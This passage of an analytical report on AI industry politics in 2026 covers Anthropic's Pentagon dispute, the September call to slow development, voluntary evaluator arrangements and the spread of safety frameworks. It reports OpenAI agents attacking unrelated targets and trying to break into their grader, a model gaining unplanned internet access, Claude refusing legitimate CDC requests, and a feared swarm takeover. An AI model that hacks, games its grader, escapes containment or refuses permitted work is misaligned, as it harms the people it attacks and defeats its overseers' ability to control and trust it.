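| Investment that 1789 Capital abandoned | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes, but Anthropic could sell the shares to others |

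The rows overlap, so they should not be added together. A company asking for an emergency order also has a strong incentive to make the danger sound large. But some of the harm had begun before the order came. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. 1789 Capital, the investment firm that withdrew, has ties to Donald Trump Jr.

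A reasonable guess is that the stand cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, plus legal fees. A cost of $500 million would be less than 1% of a year's revenue at the rate of the third quarter, when Anthropic took in $17 billion. That percentage is a poor measure of the company's sacrifice, because in February Anthropic faced a potential loss of billions and could not know that a judge would block most of the punishment a month later.

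Anthropic's growth does not show that its stand cost it nothing, either. The government made a similar argument in court, noting that the company's valuation had risen and that it still spoke freely. Judge Lin answered that this reflected her injunction, which had kept the punishment from taking full effect. Rapid growth can also hide a large loss. If the dispute had cost Anthropic $1 billion a quarter, its third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been $18 billion, and its growth would have looked rapid either way.

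The dispute may also have won Anthropic some customers, since many people in Washington and Silicon Valley praised the company for standing on principle. But its accounts don't show which subscribers joined because they admired the refusal and which wanted a better programming tool.

Anthropic still considers its politics a danger to its business. Its share-offering documents warned investors of "political backlash" over its safety positions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The prospectus also carried a similar warning about government actions (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely the harm is.

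### Criticism of Anthropic

Anthropic's red lines turned out to permit a great deal. In June, Amodei answered a question about the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International had called the strike unlawful and counted 156 dead, most of them children, and Human Rights Watch wanted it investigated as a war crime. Amodei said that even if the military had used Claude, it had not crossed the company's red lines.

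Amodei's answer was consistent with the contract, which prohibited only weapons that kill without a human decision. If Claude picked a target and an officer approved it, the contract allowed this, even if the officer had only a few seconds and no way to check. People who admired Anthropic for refusing to let AI kill may not have realized how little that refusal covered. The limit on surveillance was also narrow, since it protected only Americans.

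Anthropic also could not tell whether the military respected the limits, because it could not see what users asked Claude to do. The limits existed only in a contract, and no technical barrier enforced them. OpenAI's plan was more ambitious here, because its cleared researchers would have monitored how the military used the models. Monitoring would give a company a better chance of discovering problems, though a contractual ban makes it clearer what the company opposes. Neither company is known to have secured both a ban and monitoring.

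Pentagon officials had a different complaint, that Anthropic wanted to be consulted during operations. According to Michael, the company's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the department call Anthropic "in real time" if it needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander could take it as a requirement to phone a supplier in the middle of a battle. Michael also claimed that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the department, before it punished Anthropic, that the company had no objection.

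The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Judge Lin saw no sign of malice or negligence in the incident, but it does show that a company's safeguards can unintentionally interfere with legitimate government work.

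Amodei also made an alliance with OpenAI less likely. In the internal memo that mocked OpenAI's safeguards, he described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were telling people as "straight up lies," and the press published it within days. OpenAI's staff had just signed a letter in support of Anthropic. Anthropic also weakened its pledge to pause on February 24, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, so its record of keeping difficult promises that week was mixed.

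### Did not knowing help the Pentagon?

Google and OpenAI employees argued in an open letter that the Pentagon's pressure could work only if "none of us know where the others stand." Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, two days before Altman's memo, supports part of this claim. Hegseth argued there that Anthropic should give in because the other vendors seemed unconcerned. A person involved in the talks, apparently an official, also told Axios that the fight with Anthropic was useful for setting the tone with the other three developers.

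If Altman's memo was sincere, Hegseth was wrong about what at least one rival thought. Altman wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" in the same limits, and sources had told reporters a week earlier that executives at both OpenAI and Google shared some of the concerns. But Hegseth was right that he could find another supplier. An observer could have misread OpenAI's opinion and still predicted its conduct correctly, which is one reason to consider opinion and conduct separately when estimating how much a company's silence reveals.

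The word "only" in the letter is harder to defend. By the night of February 26, the press had reported that OpenAI claimed the same red lines as Anthropic. The government punished Anthropic the next day anyway, and OpenAI signed. Knowing a rival's position was not enough, because the outcome depended on whether that rival would turn down the contract. Altman had not promised to turn it down, and in the same memo that claimed those red lines, he announced that he was looking for a deal.

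If OpenAI and Google had both publicly refused the terms, the Pentagon would have had only xAI's Grok to replace Claude, and Axios reported that Grok was not seen as a full replacement. Hegseth might then have compromised, or used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nobody can tell from the record which he would have done.

Just Security argued for something like a joint stand by the developers. The developers had about seven weeks between Hegseth's January order and the deadline, enough time to arrange one. But xAI had accepted by mid-February, and OpenAI stood to take over classified work that Anthropic was about to lose. A formal pact would also have risked an antitrust suit, but separate public refusals would have helped Anthropic nearly as much.

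### A contract dispute, or something more?

Some people saw the dispute as an ordinary disagreement over terms, and for most of its course it was. Amodei and Michael traded drafts and polite emails for three months, and both the customer and the supplier were free to walk away. On this view, a rival's silence in February deserves little attention, because companies seldom comment on a competitor's negotiations, especially when bidding for the same work.

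On February 27, the dispute stopped being an ordinary disagreement between a customer and a supplier. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys from someone else, but Hegseth announced that thousands of other companies would be forbidden to trade with Anthropic. Altman had already written that this was "no longer just an issue between Anthropic and the [Pentagon]," and after the announcement any rival would have found it difficult to believe otherwise. A rival's refusal to comment in March is therefore more informative than the same refusal in February, although speaking had also become more dangerous.

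The D.C. Circuit's majority preserved part of the contract view, finding that Claude's restrictions, together with the unresolved dispute, could make Claude unreliable in military operations. On this account, a supplier that argues about what its product may do could be a security problem even if everyone involved is honest.

The Pentagon argued that elected officials, not a company's executives, should decide which lawful things the military does. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was not elected. Officials insisted that they had no plans for mass surveillance or the rapid use of autonomous weapons, and that they objected to a private company having a say. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI supplier, so it was not issued to punish Anthropic.

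The principle supports changing suppliers better than what Hegseth did. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier taking on vital military work while keeping control over lawful uses of its product. If that is the problem, the department could have solved it by accepting Amodei's offer to help remove Claude. Barring contractors from non-military dealings with Anthropic gave elected officials no more control over the military's decisions.

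The rivals could also use this argument to defend their conduct as principled rather than fearful or greedy. A company could dislike mass surveillance and still think that preventing it is the job of Congress and the courts. Google's and xAI's acceptance of "any lawful purpose" fits that belief. OpenAI's conduct fits it less well, because Altman first asked for exceptions that went beyond the law.

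### Fear of retaliation

The companies had good reason to be afraid. Trade groups told Judge Lin that their members worried the government would do the same to them without findings or process. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in April and one for the government, which Thayer filed. Anthropic's supporters included former judges, retired officials, Catholic theologians, and OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity, but no rival developer signed in its own name.

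That pattern fits companies that agreed with Anthropic but feared the consequences, because employees and trade groups could speak up for Anthropic while the companies took no public position. It also fits companies whose staff disagreed with them. Microsoft's brief in California shows that a company with a great deal to lose could support Anthropic openly, though Microsoft also had a business interest in continuing to work with Anthropic.

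The timing is only limited evidence of why Google stayed silent. The Pentagon had already threatened Anthropic when Google declined to comment on February 19, so fear could explain its silence. If fear of the label was all that held Google back, Lin's order in March should have made it bolder, but Google accepted the Pentagon's terms by May. However, the danger remained because the D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other label, and Google may simply have wanted the work.

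The two courts also give companies different reasons to be careful. If Lin was right, Anthropic suffered mainly because it argued in public. A rival that wanted the same limits would have done better to negotiate for them quietly, so a silent company might still have been resisting. If the D.C. Circuit's majority was right, the limits themselves created the risk, and keeping quiet would not protect a company that had them.

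CCIA warned that the September ruling could let the Pentagon exclude other contractors for enforcing openly stated terms that it finds unreasonable. Anthropic made the same point in asking for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Unless the full court reverses the ruling, a developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon has a strong reason not to adopt such terms. Its silence about limits on military use may therefore reflect only its lawyers' advice not to set any.

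## The September 2026 call to slow AI development

Few of Anthropic's rivals took its side in the Pentagon dispute. About six months later, on September 12, leaders of three rivals publicly agreed with Anthropic, within nine hours, that AI development should slow down. Some made specific promises and others only expressed approval, so observers can check whether those who made promises had done more by early December.

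### The July letter

By early summer, the leading developers were reluctant to promise to hold back alone. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from their pledges to pause, as firms in an assurance game would if they doubted their rivals would cooperate.

In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later rose to 1,171. They argued that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, which could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results. They wrote that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI deliberately.

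The signers wanted the option to slow AI development in case the technology outran them, as Stan pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) nevertheless reported that they had urged the government to slow development. Anyone who relied on that report would have attributed to more than a thousand people an opinion that some of them may not hold.

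The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Stan reported official endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI, but none from Google or Meta.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms." Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. That is useful in an assurance game, but a firm also has to believe that its rivals will hold back, and employees cannot promise that for their employers. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

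### Nine hours in September

By September the industry was under unusual pressure. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning of possible doom, and members of Congress wanted to act before the November elections. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks, known as the Hugging Face incident, on targets unrelated to their task. The agents had also tried to break into the system that graded their work.

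Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave that incident as one of two reasons to slow down. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

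Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. He also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, so a company could follow his plan and still build stronger models.

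Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded the replies in order:

| Time (US Eastern) | Who | What he endorsed | What he left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei, Anthropic | All three steps, with evaluator access at once | Whether Anthropic would slow down alone |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Which proposals he meant, and what xAI would do |
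| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The need to "pace the frontier," and evaluator access | How much OpenAI would slow down |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The "direction" of the essay | The details, and whether Google would admit evaluators |

Only Amodei and Altman promised anything specific that day. They said they would let outsiders watch them, which does not by itself slow AI development. Berkowitz's conclusion that the executives had "vowed to limit themselves" overstates what they said.

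Altman's later explanation was also hard to check. He wrote that progress would stay rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be," because safety work has costs. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast the company could otherwise go. Two days after the essay, Adelson (2026) reported a more testable version in the Hebrew article *After the Crazy Weekend*, in which Altman wanted a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe, before a developer trains a stronger model.

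Musk's support was a surprise, because he had not joined the industry's other recent calls for a slowdown. He had a business reason to support Anthropic, which rents computing power from his company. But he had also warned about AI for years, and in 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In an interview in the summer of 2026, he suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model, and a few days after Amodei's essay he again called for developers to test each other's models before release. Competitors would have the skill to find faults and a reason to look hard for them, but also a reason to exaggerate what they found if that could delay a rival's launch.

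Amodei's plan contains something like a competitor clause for countries. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. If that lead is shorter than the year or two he hoped to gain, democracies would have to slow China's progress, for example by restricting chip exports, or reach an agreement with China.

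ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three possible international agreements, which Amodei ranked by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. But inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can measure the pace of research inside a company.

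### Opposition and partial agreement

Mark Zuckerberg openly opposed a coordinated slowdown. He argued that every developer already has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely at its own pace, and that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree mainly about whether being careful puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. If it does not, each company can set its own pace and an agreement would add little. If it does, the threat of lawsuits may not offset the advantage of careless rivals. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat is weakest for the largest disasters.

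Jensen Huang of Nvidia also objected, arguing that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws." Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that would slow down, so it could lose sales if they trained fewer or smaller models.

Microsoft supported the call with reservations. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but insisted that a handful of companies should not control the effort. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the goal of safety but thought Anthropic was adding to the danger by treating Claude too much like a person.

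Huamani's news agency summary did not cover Amazon, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai. This doesn't show that they were silent, since a reporter chose which companies to include and they may have commented elsewhere. Adelson reports that both President Trump and China rejected the warnings. China's rejection is weak evidence of what Chinese developers think, since a developer that disagreed with its government would have good reason not to say so.

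### Sacks's challenge

Late on September 12, David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

A company that passed this test would reveal much more than one that failed it. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or seeking capture. Suppose also that 30% of sincere companies would slow down alone, compared with 5% of those seeking capture. If the company slows down, the observer should become about 86% confident that it is sincere. If it does not, the observer's confidence should fall only from 50% to about 42%, because most sincere companies would not slow down alone either.

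These percentages are invented, and someone who thinks nearly every sincere company would slow down alone should draw a stronger conclusion when a company doesn't. But Amodei had called for coordination because he thought a company that slowed down alone would lose ground. If he believed this, he would not slow down alone, so the fact that he didn't could hardly prove that he was insincere.

Other critics looked at who would gain from a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow everyone down. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating economic power in Anthropic.

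Anthropic's support for a slowdown that binds every company is weak evidence of sincerity, because such a slowdown would tend to preserve its lead, whereas slowing down alone would put that lead at risk. Karpf's main question is whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The answer does not depend on Amodei's motives, since even a sincere executive can overestimate how well his own company behaves.

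The laws Amodei asked for in November only partly fit the charge of regulatory capture. They would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. They would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Sacks again called this regulatory capture, arguing that large companies can absorb such fixed costs while businesses that make small custom models cannot.

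This argument is better than his dare because it is about what the rules would do. How well it holds depends on which models a law covers. Lawmakers could exempt small models, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, especially models that people can download and strip of safeguards.

Other parts of Amodei's proposal are harder to explain as regulatory capture. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying such a law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted rules for its own convenience would probably have asked for a federal law that blocked stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

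### OpenAI's pauses and its share offering

OpenAI began slowing some of its work before Amodei's essay appeared. In August it said it would slow development of Astra, then its newest model, because of cybersecurity concerns. On August 18 it also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

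In a larger pause that followed, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

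This pause began eight days after Altman endorsed Amodei's call, but the accident is enough to explain it. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI would stop after an accident than that it would slow down to prevent one.

OpenAI's earlier conduct was less careful. On September 29 the New York Times reported that executives had ignored their own staff's safety concerns months before the summer's cyberattacks. Duball adds in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. The cyberattacks may have made OpenAI more careful, in which case its record before the summer would be a poor guide to what it does next.

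Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision may have been costly, since a share offering raises money and lets employees and early investors sell their shares. But OpenAI had another way to raise money. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, or about 2% of its valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

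OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait. Karpf thought Anthropic was "beating OpenAI at its own game," and a company that is losing to a rival might prefer to sell shares later. While it stays private, OpenAI also doesn't have to publish a prospectus like the one in which Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

### Evaluators inside the companies

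In October, Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received employee-like access. OpenAI followed in mid-November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The table compares these arrangements with the companies' other voluntary steps:

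| Step | Main cost to the company | Who can check it | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Secrets or embarrassing findings may come out | Six METR staff | Anthropic cannot veto a report, but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | The same | Four organizations, each within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
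| OpenAI's pause in September | Up to eleven days of work on its strongest models | At the time, mainly OpenAI itself | OpenAI decided what to report |
| OpenAI's postponed share offering | Later access to public investors' money | Anyone | None |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | At least six weeks of progress on that model | METR, if its access extends to training schedules | The same as for Anthropic's evaluators |

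Both companies can keep some information out of a report. OpenAI can also ask for a delay, which could matter more than a redaction if it kept a warning from the public until after a launch. The value of either arrangement will depend on how often the company uses these powers, and outsiders can judge that only if the evaluators are free to say when the company has used them.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks. Their access is comparable, but a bank examiner acts for a regulator that can punish the bank, and METR can only report what it finds. Because the access is voluntary, an evaluator may also worry about losing it if its findings are harsh. A law requiring access could remove that worry. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in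 *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change a company's behavior. She thought they would also need agreed standards of measurement, a way to inform outsiders when a model fails, and a rule that the company must fix the problems they find. Without these, she warned, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise."

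Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals depends on evidence about their safeguards. METR now has access to two competing developers, so it might be able to give Anthropic this evidence about OpenAI. However, METR's agreements may not allow this, and the evidence would still not show whether other developers are careful.

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have matched these arrangements by early December. At the White House, all three agreed to outside audits, but an auditor who visits once a year would learn less than one who works in the company's offices on a company laptop. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test models before release. Those talks began after Hassabis proposed such a body in July and before Amodei's essay, so Google's part in them is not a response to the call.

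A company can easily prove that it has embedded evaluators, so if a developer still had none after a year or two, people would have some reason to wonder why. But OpenAI promised its agreements on the first day and took nine weeks to reach them, so a company that started later could still be negotiating.

### The White House commitment

On September 29 President Trump and six executives signed what the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes its four points:

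1. Companies use internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
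4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text leaves open turning the measures into law later, but it creates no new legal requirements and no penalty for violating the measures. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

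None of the four points concerns the pace of development, which helps explain how Amodei and Musk, who wanted a slowdown, could sign the same document as Zuckerberg and Huang, who did not. In the signaling model, if every company finds a promise easy enough to make, observers can't use it to tell which companies are careful. The six signatures are therefore almost no evidence of what each company thinks about slowing down.

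The signers and their allies disagreed about what the document meant. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and seemed to treat the matter as settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg both told reporters it was only "a start," although they had just taken opposite sides on what should come next.

Critics objected to the lack of enforcement. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm. Londono (2026) was more favorable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He considered the framework a positive step toward self-regulation in many ways, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

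The 2023 White House commitments were also voluntary, and companies could document only about half of what they had promised. The new document is stronger in one respect, because it calls for outside auditors, and the White House has since set a December 31 deadline for hiring them. But neither Mascellino nor Duball mentions any duty to publish the auditors' findings. If the companies keep the findings private, the public will learn little more than it did from the earlier promises.

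### Words and conduct by December

By December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, as VandeHei and Allen observed. The companies had acted to very different degrees:

| Company | Position in September | Conduct by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Called for a slowdown and promised evaluator access | Embedded evaluators; delayed its next model by at least six weeks |
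| OpenAI | Agreed and promised evaluator access | Embedded assessors; paused its strongest models for eleven days; postponed its share offering |
| Google DeepMind | Endorsed the direction | Signed the White House commitment; joined talks on a testing body |
| xAI | Endorsed the essay in three words | Signed the White House commitment; proposed that rivals test each other's models |
| Microsoft | Welcomed pacing and evaluators, with reservations | Called for regulation; was not among the six signers |
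| Meta | Opposed a coordinated slowdown | Signed the White House commitment |
| Nvidia | Opposed a slowdown and new laws | Signed the White House commitment |

Specific promises predicted conduct better than general approval did. The two companies that promised to admit evaluators did so, while the two whose leaders only praised the essay have taken no publicly known comparable step. On November 30 Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, but his endorsement again did not by itself commit Google to anything.

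With so few companies, other explanations could also fit. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported serious incidents and were under pressure from their own staff. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many of those employees thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Incidents alone don't explain the companies' positions, because Meta disclosed one in August and still opposed a coordinated slowdown six weeks later.

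Even the two most active companies did less than their warnings might suggest. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, but Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter of what it would accept if everyone had to wait. We would expect this gap from a company in an assurance game, which will give up something alone but much more if its rivals do the same. But a company that wanted credit for caution while giving up little might choose a similar number.

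OpenAI's conduct was mixed in another way. On the day Brockman signed the White House commitment, the company introduced products meant to make its AI more persistent, capable and independent. This broke no promise, since Altman had said progress would stay rapid, but it might have surprised people who had heard only that OpenAI wanted to slow down.

Meta acted largely as Zuckerberg's opposition suggested it would. He had said that each company should look after its own models, and he then signed a document that asked companies to do roughly that. Although he refused to coordinate, he did accept an outside check, at least on paper, because the document also calls for an independent auditor.

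Silence was a much weaker predictor of the positions leaders later took. In July Stan reported no endorsement of the staff letter from Google or Meta, and Musk had not joined the industry's recent calls for a slowdown. Two months later Musk backed Amodei without reservation, Hassabis backed Amodei's general direction, and Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Anyone who had taken all three silences for opposition would have been wrong about Musk and Hassabis. Other evidence available at the time was more useful. Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, Hassabis proposed his testing body in July, and Zuckerberg attacked his rivals' talk of doom on the day the staff letter came out.

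## How one company's practice becomes an industry norm

Embedded evaluators arrived at Anthropic and OpenAI only in the autumn of 2026, so it is too early to know whether rivals will adopt the practice. Published safety frameworks are a better test of how a practice spreads through the AI industry, because they have been around for three years and companies dated each one.

### Twelve frameworks in seventeen months

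The idea did not come from a company. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the nonprofit METR introduced it in 2023, and the first policy followed that September. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the frameworks and gives these dates for the first ones:

| First version | Company | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic | No government had asked for a framework of this kind |
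| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI | A month after Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind | Four days before the Seoul pledge |
| June 17, 2024 | Naver, a South Korean internet company | Had signed the pledge |
| July 2, 2024 | Magic, an American coding startup | Had not yet signed |
| February 3 to 9, 2025 | Meta, G42 of Abu Dhabi, Microsoft, Amazon | The week before the Paris summit |
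| February 10 to 17, 2025 | xAI (a draft), Cohere of Canada, Nvidia | During the summit or just after it |

Sixteen companies made the pledge on May 21, 2024, promising the British and South Korean governments that they would publish a framework before the Paris summit. Each agreed to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, to explain how it will stay below that level and, if it cannot, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (text reproduced in AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Magic, Nvidia and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, days before the deadline (MLex, 2025).

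Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Of the other two, IBM summarized its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is stricter and counts all eight as having failed to keep their promise.

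Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026, so the practice had not reached a new company in 19 months.

### What spread and what did not

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements in March 2025 and again that December:

| Element | March | December |
|---|---|---|
| How the company will update the framework | 12 | 12 |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 10 | 12 |
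| Protection of model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | 7 |

The elements that every company adopted mostly leave it free to decide later. All twelve companies explain how they may change their policies, but three set no thresholds for dangerous abilities. Nearly all the policies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Meta and G42 leave out automated AI research, which worries Anthropic and OpenAI most. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its second framework, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own.

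Counting elements also makes the frameworks look more alike than they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the best practices had not spread beyond the companies that introduced them.

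Companies copied each other least in governance, although governance practices should have been the easiest to copy because they require no new science. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Three others mentioned a similar role, and eight mentioned none. Anthropic is also the only company that publishes redlines, marked-up copies that show every change to its policy. xAI set a numerical limit on how often a model could lie in a test called MASK and still be released. No other company is on record as adopting the limit, and xAI replaced it in June 2026 with a general statement about acceptable risk.

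### Imitation, government pressure or expected law

Some companies adopted the practice without a deadline, as we would expect if they were imitating a leader. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, and Magic published seven months before it signed the pledge. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the pledge itself drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. But Google DeepMind published so close to the Seoul summit that it probably knew the pledge was coming, and Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Imitation alone may therefore account for only two or three of the twelve.

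Government pressure should produce a rush near a deadline, and seven frameworks did appear within 15 days in February 2025. Nine companies published in the nine months after the Seoul pledge, so at an even rate fewer than one would have published in any 15 days. The deadline must have determined when most of these companies published, and perhaps whether some published at all. The pressure was still mild, because the pledge carried no penalty and eight companies missed the deadline without any obvious consequence.

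The expectation of legislation is a weaker explanation for the first versions, at least in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict California safety bill in September 2024, five months before the February rush. He did not sign a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, until September 2025, after all twelve companies had published. The legislators were copying the companies, and they acknowledged in the law's findings, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice."

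European law is harder to rule out as an explanation. The AI Act was already law by February 2025, and drafts of the code of practice were circulating. A company might also publish a framework to persuade legislators that no law is needed, and the dates would look the same.

The law's influence is easier to see in later versions. xAI replaced its framework on December 30, 2025, two days before California's law took effect. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework eleven days earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links five developers' fuller frameworks to the approaching American and European deadlines, though it describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth."

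A nonprofit proposed the practice, one company tried it, and a few others followed. Governments then got most of the rest to adopt it by setting a deadline. If embedded evaluators spread in the same way, most developers will not let them in until a government asks.

### What the laws require

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
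| Who needs a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | Signatories with the most advanced models |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office |
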